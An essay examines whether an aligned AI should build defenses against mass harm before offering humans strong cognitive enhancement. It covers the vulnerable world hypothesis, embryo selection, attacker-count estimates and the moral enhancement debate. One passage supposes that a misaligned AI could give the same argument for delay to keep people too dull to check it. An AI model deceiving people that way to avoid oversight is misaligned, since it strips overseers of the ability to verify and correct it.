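# Defense-first sequencing of human cognitive enhancement

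## The question and what it assumes

Defense-first sequencing is the proposal that an advanced AI should do two beneficial things in a set order, first protecting people against mass harm and then enhancing human cognition. Protection could include, for instance, watching for new diseases, hardening power and water systems, and preparing vaccines that factories can produce within weeks. Cognitive enhancement means any intervention that raises a person's general reasoning ability.

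The question assumes an imaginary situation in which an aligned AI, one that actually pursues people's good, has worked out how to make human beings much better at reasoning. Nearly everyone who accepted the offer would use it for ordinary purposes such as medicine, engineering or running their own affairs. But a very small number of people would like to kill on a vast scale, and they would reason better too. The AI can offer enhancement now or withhold it while it builds defenses. If it withholds enhancement from the public, it can still enhance the staff of public health agencies, cyber defense centers and similar bodies first, which is called institutions-first enhancement. With either form of delay, sick people wait longer for cures that smarter researchers might have found.

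This choice raises two questions that are easily confused. One is whether stronger defenses would make it safe to enhance everybody. The other is whether defensive institutions would keep their advantage if they were enhanced first. Suppose the staff of a disease-control agency gain 40 IQ points ten years before the public does. Once the public catches up, the staff lose their intellectual advantage, and only what they built in those ten years remains. If they fitted every public building with air filters that remove viruses of any kind, losing the advantage may hardly matter. If they spent the decade answering threats one at a time, safety depended on staying ahead and ends when the head start does. A short head start can therefore be worth more than a long one, depending on what is built during it.

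### Strong enhancement and the routes to it

A few extra IQ points would not make the problem serious. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), an essay by an advocate of human intelligence amplification about its dangers, counts an increase of roughly 30 or 50 IQ points as strong, enough to take a person from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 30 points would lift an average person to about the top 2 percent, and 50 points to roughly the top one in 2,300.

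Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck, but settles for IQ as a stand-in because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. The definition excludes kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation, so an enhanced person need not be any better disposed toward others. Benson-Tilsen lists this as a worry in the essay, comparing a more capable but no wiser humanity to a three-year-old with an adult's strength and a three-year-old's self-control.

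Companies already sell one kind of enhancement, embryo selection, though its effect is modest. When a couple going through in vitro fertilization has several embryos, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA, and software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a "polygenic score". The parents can then pick the embryo that scores highest. The American startup Nucleus Genomics launched such a service in June 2025 and released new prediction models in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company projects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos. That gap overstates the benefit, because without the test parents would get an average embryo, not the worst one. The projected gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the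 gain from a predictor sold by Herasight, a competitor, at 6 to 9 points.

Choosing among embryos will not produce a gain of 30 points. If the scores of sibling embryos follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 7.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The best of a hundred is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of nearly 12 points. A couple would need on the order of ten billion embryos to gain 30 points.

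Even the 7 points are a projection from a model, since nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection into adulthood. That wait is unavoidable because, in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, a score of this type predicted almost nothing in infancy and explained 12 percent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising claims for US industry, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already reported that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025), and its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) puts selection for intelligence outside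 reproductive medicine altogether. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided. The service remains on sale, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, from December 2026, lists intelligence among the traits that Nucleus offers to predict.

A strong gain through heredity would require germline engineering, in which scientists assemble a genome rich in favorable variants instead of selecting among genomes that arise by chance. They might edit stem cells, or put cells through repeated rounds of selection in a dish. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) estimates the possible gain using a polygenic score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ. Such a score has a correlation with IQ of a little over one third, so raising it by ten standard deviations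 should raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. This assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the observed range, since no one has ever lived whose genome scored ten standard deviations above the mean. To develop into a healthy baby, the engineered cell would also need the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active. Biologists do not fully know what that state is or how to produce it. In the discussion beneath *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly bring the technique within five or ten years, while another offered fifty years as a wild guess.

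Embryo selection and germline engineering both take a generation, because the child has to grow up. Drugs, brain implants and gene editing in adult brain cells would act on people who are already alive, but their prospects are poorer. Benson-Tilsen's overview dismisses nootropics, drugs taken to sharpen thinking, as far too weak. It estimates that implants would probably need more than a million connections to the brain to have a major effect on problem-solving. The devices of 2024 had fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. An optimistic upper limit for adult gene editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would count as strong enhancement. But the editing tools damage DNA and would not reach many brain cells, and some of the relevant genes act only in childhood. In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen still rated reproductive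 genetics the most likely route to strong enhancement. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* points out a more basic problem, which is that it is hard to have good grounds for thinking that a method raises general intelligence at all.

At the end of 2026, nobody can give a living adult 30 more IQ points, and the question supposes that an AI has found a way. The method makes a large practical difference because it affects how long any head start could last. With engineered embryos, the world would have some twenty years' notice before the first enhanced adult, whereas a drug or an implant could reach a would-be attacker as fast as suppliers could distribute it.

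### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Why should a few ill-disposed people weigh so heavily against the good that enhancement would do for billions? The most careful statement of the fear dates from 2019, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

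- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems, above all where states see their vital security at stake.
- People's motives vary as widely as human motives do now. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom's name for these few is the "apocalyptic residual".

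Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets this threshold well below extinction because he is considering whether the danger could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance, and the loss of a billion people is enough for that purpose.

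The central thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could have begged other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have listened without an explanation, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government might have closed the physics departments, but the banned students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently, and nobody could have removed all the glass and batteries from the world. In Bostrom's scenario, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious sooner or later start to destroy cities.

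This is a "Type-1 vulnerability," a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The paper's other types involve governments with reasons to strike first, harms that add up from millions of small acts, and accidents. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still be a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

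Enhancement bears on the word "easy", because how easy a thing is depends partly on who attempts it. A project that now takes five trained people a year might take one much cleverer person a few months, so a technology could cross the Type-1 line without changing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which makes at least 8,000 people worldwide. If some method of mass killing takes an IQ of 145 to work out, the standard IQ scale fits the whole world, and destructive motives are equally common at every level of intelligence, then roughly 11 of those 8,000 could work it out. If everyone's IQ rose by 30 points, nearly 1,300 could. The true increase would surely be smaller, because an attack also takes money, materials, patience and practical skill, which a higher IQ does not supply. The number of potential defenders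 with an IQ of at least 145 would grow by the same factor, from a far larger base.

A black ball may not exist. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which black-ball capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and allows for positions in between. Someone whose view is close to the friendly hypothesis has little reason to make anyone wait for enhancement.

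Nielsen also argues that the laws of physics alone do not determine which world is the real one. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. If that is right, people can make their world less vulnerable by changing its circumstances. Bostrom also accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable. This is why there is interest in having protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones, a policy Bostrom calls differential technological development. But adequate protection may be impossible for some weapons, and the world would stay vulnerable to those however long it waited.

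### Withholding knowledge and withholding ability

The obvious alternative to delay is to make people smarter and keep dangerous knowledge from them. An AI can decline to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, but it can't limit general reasoning ability to safe uses, because the skills that go into designing a vaccine, such as forming a hypothesis and seeing why an experiment failed, also help someone design a disease. A person with enough of that ability can also rediscover what was withheld, so Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best. Nielsen adds that new weapons seldom come about by chance, because there are far too many possibilities to try at random and it takes improved understanding to direct the search. Nielsen's example is Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee in general terms what a crude bomb would take but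 held back the details. A physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the published interview and carried out the design. Reasoning could not supply the plutonium, and controls on materials still work against clever people wherever the materials are scarce. Where they are not scarce, an AI that has raised someone's general ability has little left to withhold, and can only decide whom to enhance and when.

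### What an aligned AI would still not settle

The argument assumes that the AI is aligned, which sets aside the suspicion that it wants to keep people dull for its own purposes. This assumption also removes the reason some advocates of enhancement give for haste. Benson-Tilsen's overview argues that we need much smarter humans because people alive now cannot work out how to build a powerful AI that leads to a good future. If such an AI already exists, the case for enhancing people soon has to rest on how enhancement would benefit them.

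One of those gains is a better chance of checking up on the AI. The AI is assumed to be aligned, but people may have no way to confirm this. An AI with bad intentions could make the same argument for waiting until the defenses are ready, and people of ordinary ability would have trouble telling the two apart. Delaying enhancement prolongs this difficulty even when the AI is honest.

Even an aligned AI has to judge whether a defense will hold against attacks that no one has yet invented, and it may be wrong. Alignment also does not give it control over everyone else, so a rival company or government with a similar method could offer enhancement on its own schedule.

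Fairness is the remaining difficulty, especially for the idea of enhancing institutions first. Benson-Tilsen assumes that strong enhancement would be open to all, because restricting it seems largely infeasible and is ethically fraught. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an inventor need not share a method as soon as it works, but sees strong moral reasons to share it and expects justified conflict if the inventor refuses. An AI that cared about people's good would take those reasons seriously, and it would have to explain to everyone outside the chosen agencies why they must wait.

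## The argument for building defenses first

Six premises lead to the conclusion that an AI should build defenses before it makes people smarter:

1. Reasoning ability helps people find ways to cause mass harm.
2. A few people want to cause it.
3. No one can give the ability to everybody except those few.
4. Defenders can build protections before the public gains the ability.
5. The protections go on working after attackers have gained it too.
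6. The harm avoided outweighs what people lose by waiting.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that enhancement is dangerous, which could equally support the conclusion that nobody should ever become smarter. The case for delay also requires that defenders can build lasting protection in the meantime. If the protection stops working once attackers catch up, waiting only postpones the catastrophe. The following sections cover premises 4 to 6. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly about people, and some evidence on them already exists.

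### Differential technological development

The idea of developing technologies in a safe order is older than the debate about enhancement. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that bans would work. Somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and an imperfect ban is useless against something like a self-replicating nanobot, where a single breach could be fatal. But governments, funders and researchers have some influence over how fast each technology arrives, and therefore over which arrives first.

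Nanotechnology was the main example. Suppose engineers learn to build an "assembler", a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Someone could use it to make a replicator that destroys the biosphere, or to build a sort of immune system against replicators. The immune system should be working before many independent powers own assemblers, because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. For biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up the development of vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

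This reasoning doesn't require that anyone can stop a technology for good. Bostrom argued in 2019 that even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it still matters when they do. Where protection cannot come first, a shorter gap between the threat and the protection leaves less time for disaster. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if they had come before. Cryptographers are now trying something similar by developing encryption that will withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's codes.

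The principle is hard to apply to enhancement because general reasoning ability is both dangerous and protective. Bostrom originally treated enhancement as protective. *Existential Risks* lists intelligence augmentation among the technologies that could reduce many risks at once, and finds a strong initial case for pursuing it as vigorously as possible. Sandberg, however, names human enhancement as a technology whose overall effect is unsettled or deeply contested. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reports that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive while others call them obviously offensive. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) warns that intelligence augmentation may create new risks of misuse even if it helps people cope with a rogue AI.

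This disagreement is partly about how many people have to act. Bostrom was optimistic in 2002 because he thought smarter people could choose better policies and enforce necessary rules, but that takes cooperation among a great many of them, while a smarter attacker may need none. He also held that a development which helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it, in which case it adds to their lead over potential enemies. Institutions-first enhancement extends that exception from countries to agencies.

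Bostrom acknowledged that getting the order right does not by itself solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction still has the advantage once technology has fully matured. Nielsen calls the worst of these cases "dominant recipes for ruin". A recipe for ruin is a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. A dominant one is extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technologies people have. Premise 5 is false for any dominant recipe, and Nielsen thinks some form of self-replicating nanobot could plausibly be one.

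*Existential Risks* considers a similar case, in which dangerous replicators are much easier to build than a reliable immune system. Bostrom concluded that the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until countermeasures were in place, by force if a country refused to cooperate. The equivalent for enhancement would go much further than asking people to wait a few years, because an AI would keep everyone from becoming smarter until a defense existed, which might never happen.

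Even a short wait could be hard to enforce. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can make it cheaply and out of sight. A pill that made people much smarter would be extremely hard to ban. The AI in the thought experiment has an advantage at first because only it knows the method. Technical monopolies can last. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced computer chips, whose rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. But the wait can last only as long as the monopoly does, unless other governments and companies agree to wait as well.

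### Counting the able attackers

Enhancement matters even more for attacks that are harder than the earlier example, which required an IQ of 145. Suppose, again only for illustration, that some method of mass killing requires an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above the mean. If ability follows a bell curve, about 253,000 of the world's 8 billion people qualify. If everyone then gains 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, 160 on the old scale is only two standard deviations above the new mean, and 182 million people reach it.

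Most of the people able to carry out the attack are harmless. But if the apocalyptic residual is again one person in a million at every level of ability, the expected number who are both able and willing rises from 0.25 to 182, a factor of about 720.

As a formula, the expected number of able attackers is N × d × Q(t − g). N is the population, d is the destructive share, t is the ability that the attack requires, g is the gain from enhancement, and Q(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. Because a bell curve thins out faster and faster toward its end, the increase depends heavily on how hard the attack is:

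| IQ the attack requires (old scale) | Able attackers before | Able attackers after a 30-point gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 182 | 4,000 | 22-fold |
| 145 | 11 | 1,270 | 120-fold |
| 160 | 0.25 | 182 | 720-fold |
| 175 | 0.002 | 11 | 4,700-fold |

If an IQ of 130 were enough to devastate civilization, 182 people would be in a position to do it today. This hasn't happened, so either no method that easy exists yet or something other than intelligence is stopping them. The new danger from enhancement comes mainly from attacks so hard that probably nobody today is both able and willing to attempt them. The estimates for these attacks are also the least reliable, because too few people score above 160 to check whether the bell curve still holds there.

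The risk would rise by less than the 720-fold increase in able attackers. An expected number of 0.25 before enhancement means a 22 percent chance that at least one such person is alive. If a single user could devastate civilization and every able attacker were certain to succeed, enhancement would raise the risk from 22 percent to near certainty, less than a fivefold increase. If each attacker had only a 1 percent chance of success, the risk would rise from about 0.25 percent to 84 percent. The increase in attackers therefore matters most for attacks that usually fail, which is probably true of most attacks.

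The formula also gives a target for the defenses. Its result depends only on the difference between the required ability and the gain from enhancement, so defenses must raise the required ability by as much as enhancement raises people's ability. After a 30-point gain, an attack that used to take an IQ of 160 would have to take one of 190. If the defenses raised the requirement only halfway, to 175, there would be 11 able attackers, up from a quarter of one before enhancement. Some defenses block attacks without being hard to outwit. To offset the increase in able attackers completely, these would have to stop about 99.86 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Stopping 99 percent would still leave the equivalent of nearly two unhindered attackers.

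The required ability can also fall without any enhancement, as tools improve and knowledge spreads. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* repeats a quip by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The quip isn't a measurement, but at that rate the required IQ would fall by 30 points in 45 years. The world would then have the 182 able attackers without enhancing anyone, so people who would never enhance anyone need defenses too.

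### Could an AI leave out the destructive few?

The figure of one in a million is a guess. Bostrom supports it by observing that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that the residual can grow or shrink, and proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of it. The title refers to Ye Wenjie, a brilliant astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien civilization to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, governments can reduce the number of would-be attackers by resisting totalitarianism and deradicalizing its followers. They can also increase it, and Ćirković worries that wider surveillance might do so, even if well intended.

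Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would lower the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. The next such weapon might let an average person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each further factor of ten as roughly equally likely. At the top of that range, one willing user would be enough, so it matters little whether there are 8,000 or 4,000. Premise 2 can therefore hold even if the guess is far off, provided the true number is not close to zero.

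The AI could test people and refuse to enhance the destructive ones. A test that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly rejected 1 percent of everyone else would turn away 80 million harmless people and still pass 80 of the 8,000 destructive ones. After enhancement, about two of those 80 would be able to carry out the attack that takes an IQ of 160, about seven times as many destructive people as could before anyone was enhanced. To keep that number from rising at all, the test could miss no more than about one destructive person in 720. It would also have to predict who will become destructive later, since someone who passes at 20 may be radicalized by 40.

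Bostrom thinks screening is more useful when only a small group, such as the staff of one type of laboratory, has access to a dangerous technology. Even then, it helps only for the first few years, until the technology becomes easy enough for others to use. An aligned AI might judge character far better than any existing test, so premise 3 is open to doubt. But the AI would have to be almost perfect and keep the method away from everyone it refused.

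### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of cleverness

The calculation assumes that attackers lack only intelligence, but the history of terrorism suggests otherwise. On March 20, 1995, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, this was the most extensive known biological weapons program outside a government. It failed even though the cult was well funded and had its own biologist.

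The fullest account is Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which draws on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, as saying that the cult did better with chemistry than with biology because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow the recipe. A higher IQ does not supply that feel. Nielsen describes a broader form of the objection, that an army of super-Einsteins might advance science surprisingly little because so much of science depends on observing the world, sometimes over long periods.

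How much this weakens the argument depends on how the bottlenecks combine. If only one able attacker in a hundred also has the materials and the practical skill, enhancement raises the expected number of attackers from 0.0025 to 1.8. That is still a 720-fold increase, but 1.8 attackers are a far smaller threat than 182. If practical skill were all that mattered, enhancement would add no attackers and premise 1 would be false for that weapon.

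That extreme is hard to believe. Working out why a culture died or a device failed depends partly on reasoning, so a cleverer group should need fewer attempts to learn the craft. Such a group may also keep trying after it fails. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum, so a similar cult that was better at diagnosing its failures might eventually have succeeded. The need for craft may also be shrinking. Sandberg expects AI-assisted genomics and laboratory automation to put dangerous biology within reach of more people. Enhanced scientists would have legitimate reasons to automate laboratory work further, and an attacker could then buy automated work that would otherwise take skill to do.

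Aum Shinrikyo is only one case, so it cannot settle the matter. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the cult's biological program as key evidence partly because there are so few cases to study. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, notes that writers who discount the threat cite Aum, and so do writers who don't. Aum's failures are good evidence that a motivated, well-funded group of unenhanced people can fall short, but weaker evidence about what the same people could do with 30 more IQ points. Still, the failures suggest that 182 is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, and that restricting materials and equipment would hinder even very clever attackers.

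### Would smarter people be more peaceful?

The calculation also holds the destructive share constant at one in a million, but that share might fall as people became smarter. The journalist Ronald Bailey argues this in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an article on the Oxford Martin School's website. He is replying to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who fear that cognitive enhancement will help malicious people do more harm. Bailey points to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, which in the United States came to about 22 points between 1932 and 2002. Meanwhile, wars between countries fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium. Over a longer period, England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6.

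These trends show that a population can score much higher on intelligence tests without becoming more violent. But the link between intelligence and peacefulness would have to be extremely strong to cancel a 720-fold rise in able attackers. It would have to shrink the apocalyptic residual from 8,000 people to about 11 worldwide, with each additional IQ point removing a fifth of the remaining destructive people.

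Even a very generous reading of Bailey's figures falls short of this. The fortyfold decline in English murder began some six centuries before the American IQ gains, and in a different country, but suppose a 22-point rise in IQ caused all of it. At the same rate, a 30-point rise would reduce violence about 150-fold, which would leave 1.2 able attackers after enhancement, nearly five times as many as before. Murder is also a poor guide to the desire to end civilization. Many killings come out of quarrels and robberies, which better judgment might well prevent, whereas someone who wants to end civilization may have thought about it carefully. Bailey's evidence on war also stops before the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine.

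The objection can be combined with the assumption that few attackers have the necessary materials and skill. If smarter people were ten times less likely to want mass destruction, and only one able attacker in a hundred had those materials and that skill, the expected number after enhancement would be 0.18, slightly below the 0.25 in the original calculation. Anyone who finds both assumptions reasonable has grounds for enhancing people sooner, although the number would still be about 70 times the number before enhancement under the same limit on materials and skill.

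The Flynn effect also raises a difficulty for the calculation itself. On a bell curve, a gain of 22 points means the share of Americans who could reach a 1932 score of 160 grew about 180-fold by 2002. Few people would say the country had 180 times as many geniuses per head. Most likely, much of the gain was in test-taking or particular skills rather than general reasoning, so the Flynn effect is weak evidence of what real enhancement would do to violence. If general reasoning did improve that much, the United States went most of the way to a strong enhancement without anyone devastating civilization. That would be some reassurance, but for more than half of those seventy years nobody knew how to engineer a pathogen.

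## Other orders: better motives, chosen people, monitoring, or everyone at once

If smarter people would find it easier to cause mass harm, an AI could build defenses before enhancing anyone, but it would have other options. It could make people kinder first. It could start by enhancing a few people it has reason to trust, or monitor everyone closely enough to stop attacks before they are carried out. It could also conclude that waiting is a mistake and enhance everyone at once.

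### Better motives first

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. Harris (2010) quotes their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* before attacking it. Persson and Savulescu reason that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Science lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Among billions of people, a few will want to do that harm unless humanity becomes far more moral, and no one yet knows how to achieve this. They conclude that until someone does, cognitive enhancement is in one respect a change for the worse. If safe moral enhancement is ever developed, they see strong reasons to make it compulsory.

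Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, use "Ultimate Harm" to mean making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They argue that no one could do equal good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. They see the same imbalance in ordinary life, where most drivers could kill several people on any given day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009 and probably saved everyone aboard. Persson and Savulescu reply that such a rescue requires a threat within the rescuer's reach, which rarely arises, whereas people nearly always have the opportunity to kill.

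Smallpox vaccination is a better example for Harris because it protected people permanently. Persson and Savulescu respond that permanent protection against one disease leaves a killer free to use a different one. Their reply is also an objection to defense-first sequencing if the defenses are a series of vaccines, each against a single disease.

The weakness of putting motives first is the delay. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that developing biological moral enhancement requires much more science, and that cognitive enhancement may make that science possible. Halting science for safety would therefore also halt the search for the remedy, a position Fenton describes as "damned if you do, damned if you don't".

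Fenton also disputes how the 2008 paper weighs the stakes. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replies that the gain is far from small for people living with disease, disability or crop failure, and that refusing enhancement could also threaten survival, for instance if unenhanced scientists failed to solve climate change in time.

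In their 2011 reply to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu defended giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe. This answers the complaint about the stakes but, as *The current debate* observes, does not resolve the dilemma. *The current debate* then proposes developing cognitive and moral enhancement together. Persson and Savulescu took a similar position against Harris. They denied that they had ever wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since it might be necessary for finding moral enhancement soon enough, and asked, "Why can't we have both?" Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, still argue that the original proposal endangers the development of moral enhancement itself.

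An advanced AI would largely remove Fenton's dilemma, because it could do the research while people remained unenhanced. Improving motives first is therefore a stronger alternative in the thought experiment than it was in the philosophers' debate. It still faces the problem that a few attackers are enough to use a very destructive weapon.

Bostrom does not show the calculation behind his estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, but it is short. Suppose that devastating civilization takes some unknown number of attackers between one and a million, a range of six orders of magnitude, and that each order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the true number. If R people are able and willing, the probability that they are enough is log₁₀(R) ÷ 6. Halving R subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, from log₁₀(R), so the probability falls by 0.3 ÷ 6,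 or 5 percentage points. If the range covered only three orders of magnitude, the probability would fall by 10 points. When devastation is otherwise nearly certain, a fall of 5 to 10 points is also a cut of 5 to 10 percent.

The same formula shows how much moral enhancement would have to achieve. In the earlier example of an attack that takes an IQ of 145, a 30-point gain for everyone raised the number of able attackers from 11 to about 1,270. If the number needed is between one and a million, this raises the risk from 17 percent to 52 percent. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction would lower it to 47 percent. To return it to 17 percent, moral enhancement would have to reform about 99 percent of them.

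Those are also the people least likely to volunteer. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, want moral enhancement to be voluntary because they fear a compulsory program could lead to political repression. But suppose nine in ten ordinary people accepted the treatment and only one in ten would-be destroyers did. If it worked on everyone who took it, the residual would shrink by a tenth and the risk would fall by less than one percentage point.

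Compulsion would reach more of them, but the philosophers disagree sharply about how much freedom would be lost. Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people have to remain free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most decent people do now, and that someone who could never bring himself to commit murder is no less free for that. Their reply is persuasive about people who have already had the treatment, but it doesn't justify imposing it on those who refuse.

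Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether either cognitive or moral enhancement can come before the other. They define cognitive enhancement by its aim, cognitive flourishing, which takes more than knowing many facts. They imagine Derek, who spends nearly all his time memorizing sports statistics while his relationships suffer, and who knows too little else to make sensible everyday decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, which many philosophers rank as the highest cognitive good. Most writers on wisdom also hold that a wise person cannot be wicked, though Carter and Gordon acknowledge that one of the philosophers they rely on disagrees. If the majority is right, anyone who aims at full cognitive flourishing is already aiming at some moral improvement. Moral enhancement also depends on cognitive improvement. Gratitude, anger and compassion involve judgments about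 what someone has done or suffered, so a treatment that improved these emotions would have to improve the judgments too.

A gain of 30 IQ points could still be unsafe. Reasoning ability is only one part of cognitive flourishing, and Carter and Gordon do not claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make people moral. They advise dropping the two labels and asking what each enhancement would do, including whether people would treat one another better and whether destructive technology would become more likely.

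An AI could act on that advice by combining both improvements in one treatment and never offering the gain in reasoning alone. This would solve the problem of volunteers, because a would-be destroyer who refused the treatment would gain no ability. There would still be 11 able attackers if every member of the residual refused, and about 13 if all of them accepted and the treatment reformed 99 percent. A combined treatment is the best version of putting motives first, but it works only if the moral part almost never fails and no rival can sell the gain in reasoning separately. Persson and Savulescu admit that even ordinary moral enhancement is not imminent and may take too long to discover.

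Less reliable moral enhancement could still help indirectly. Bostrom notes that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and better able to govern dangerous technology. That benefit would come from the well-meaning majority, so it wouldn't depend on reaching the residual.

### Chosen people first

The AI could leave human nature alone and choose carefully whom to enhance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose something like this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the world to stop developing AI and then give enhanced researchers years or decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. The researchers should be "visibly altruistic and charitable" from the start, gain intelligence only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution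 with well-designed incentives.

Yudkowsky and Soares trust modestly smarter humans more than an AI because such humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Scientists get attached to their theories and often give them up only after repeated failures. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't.

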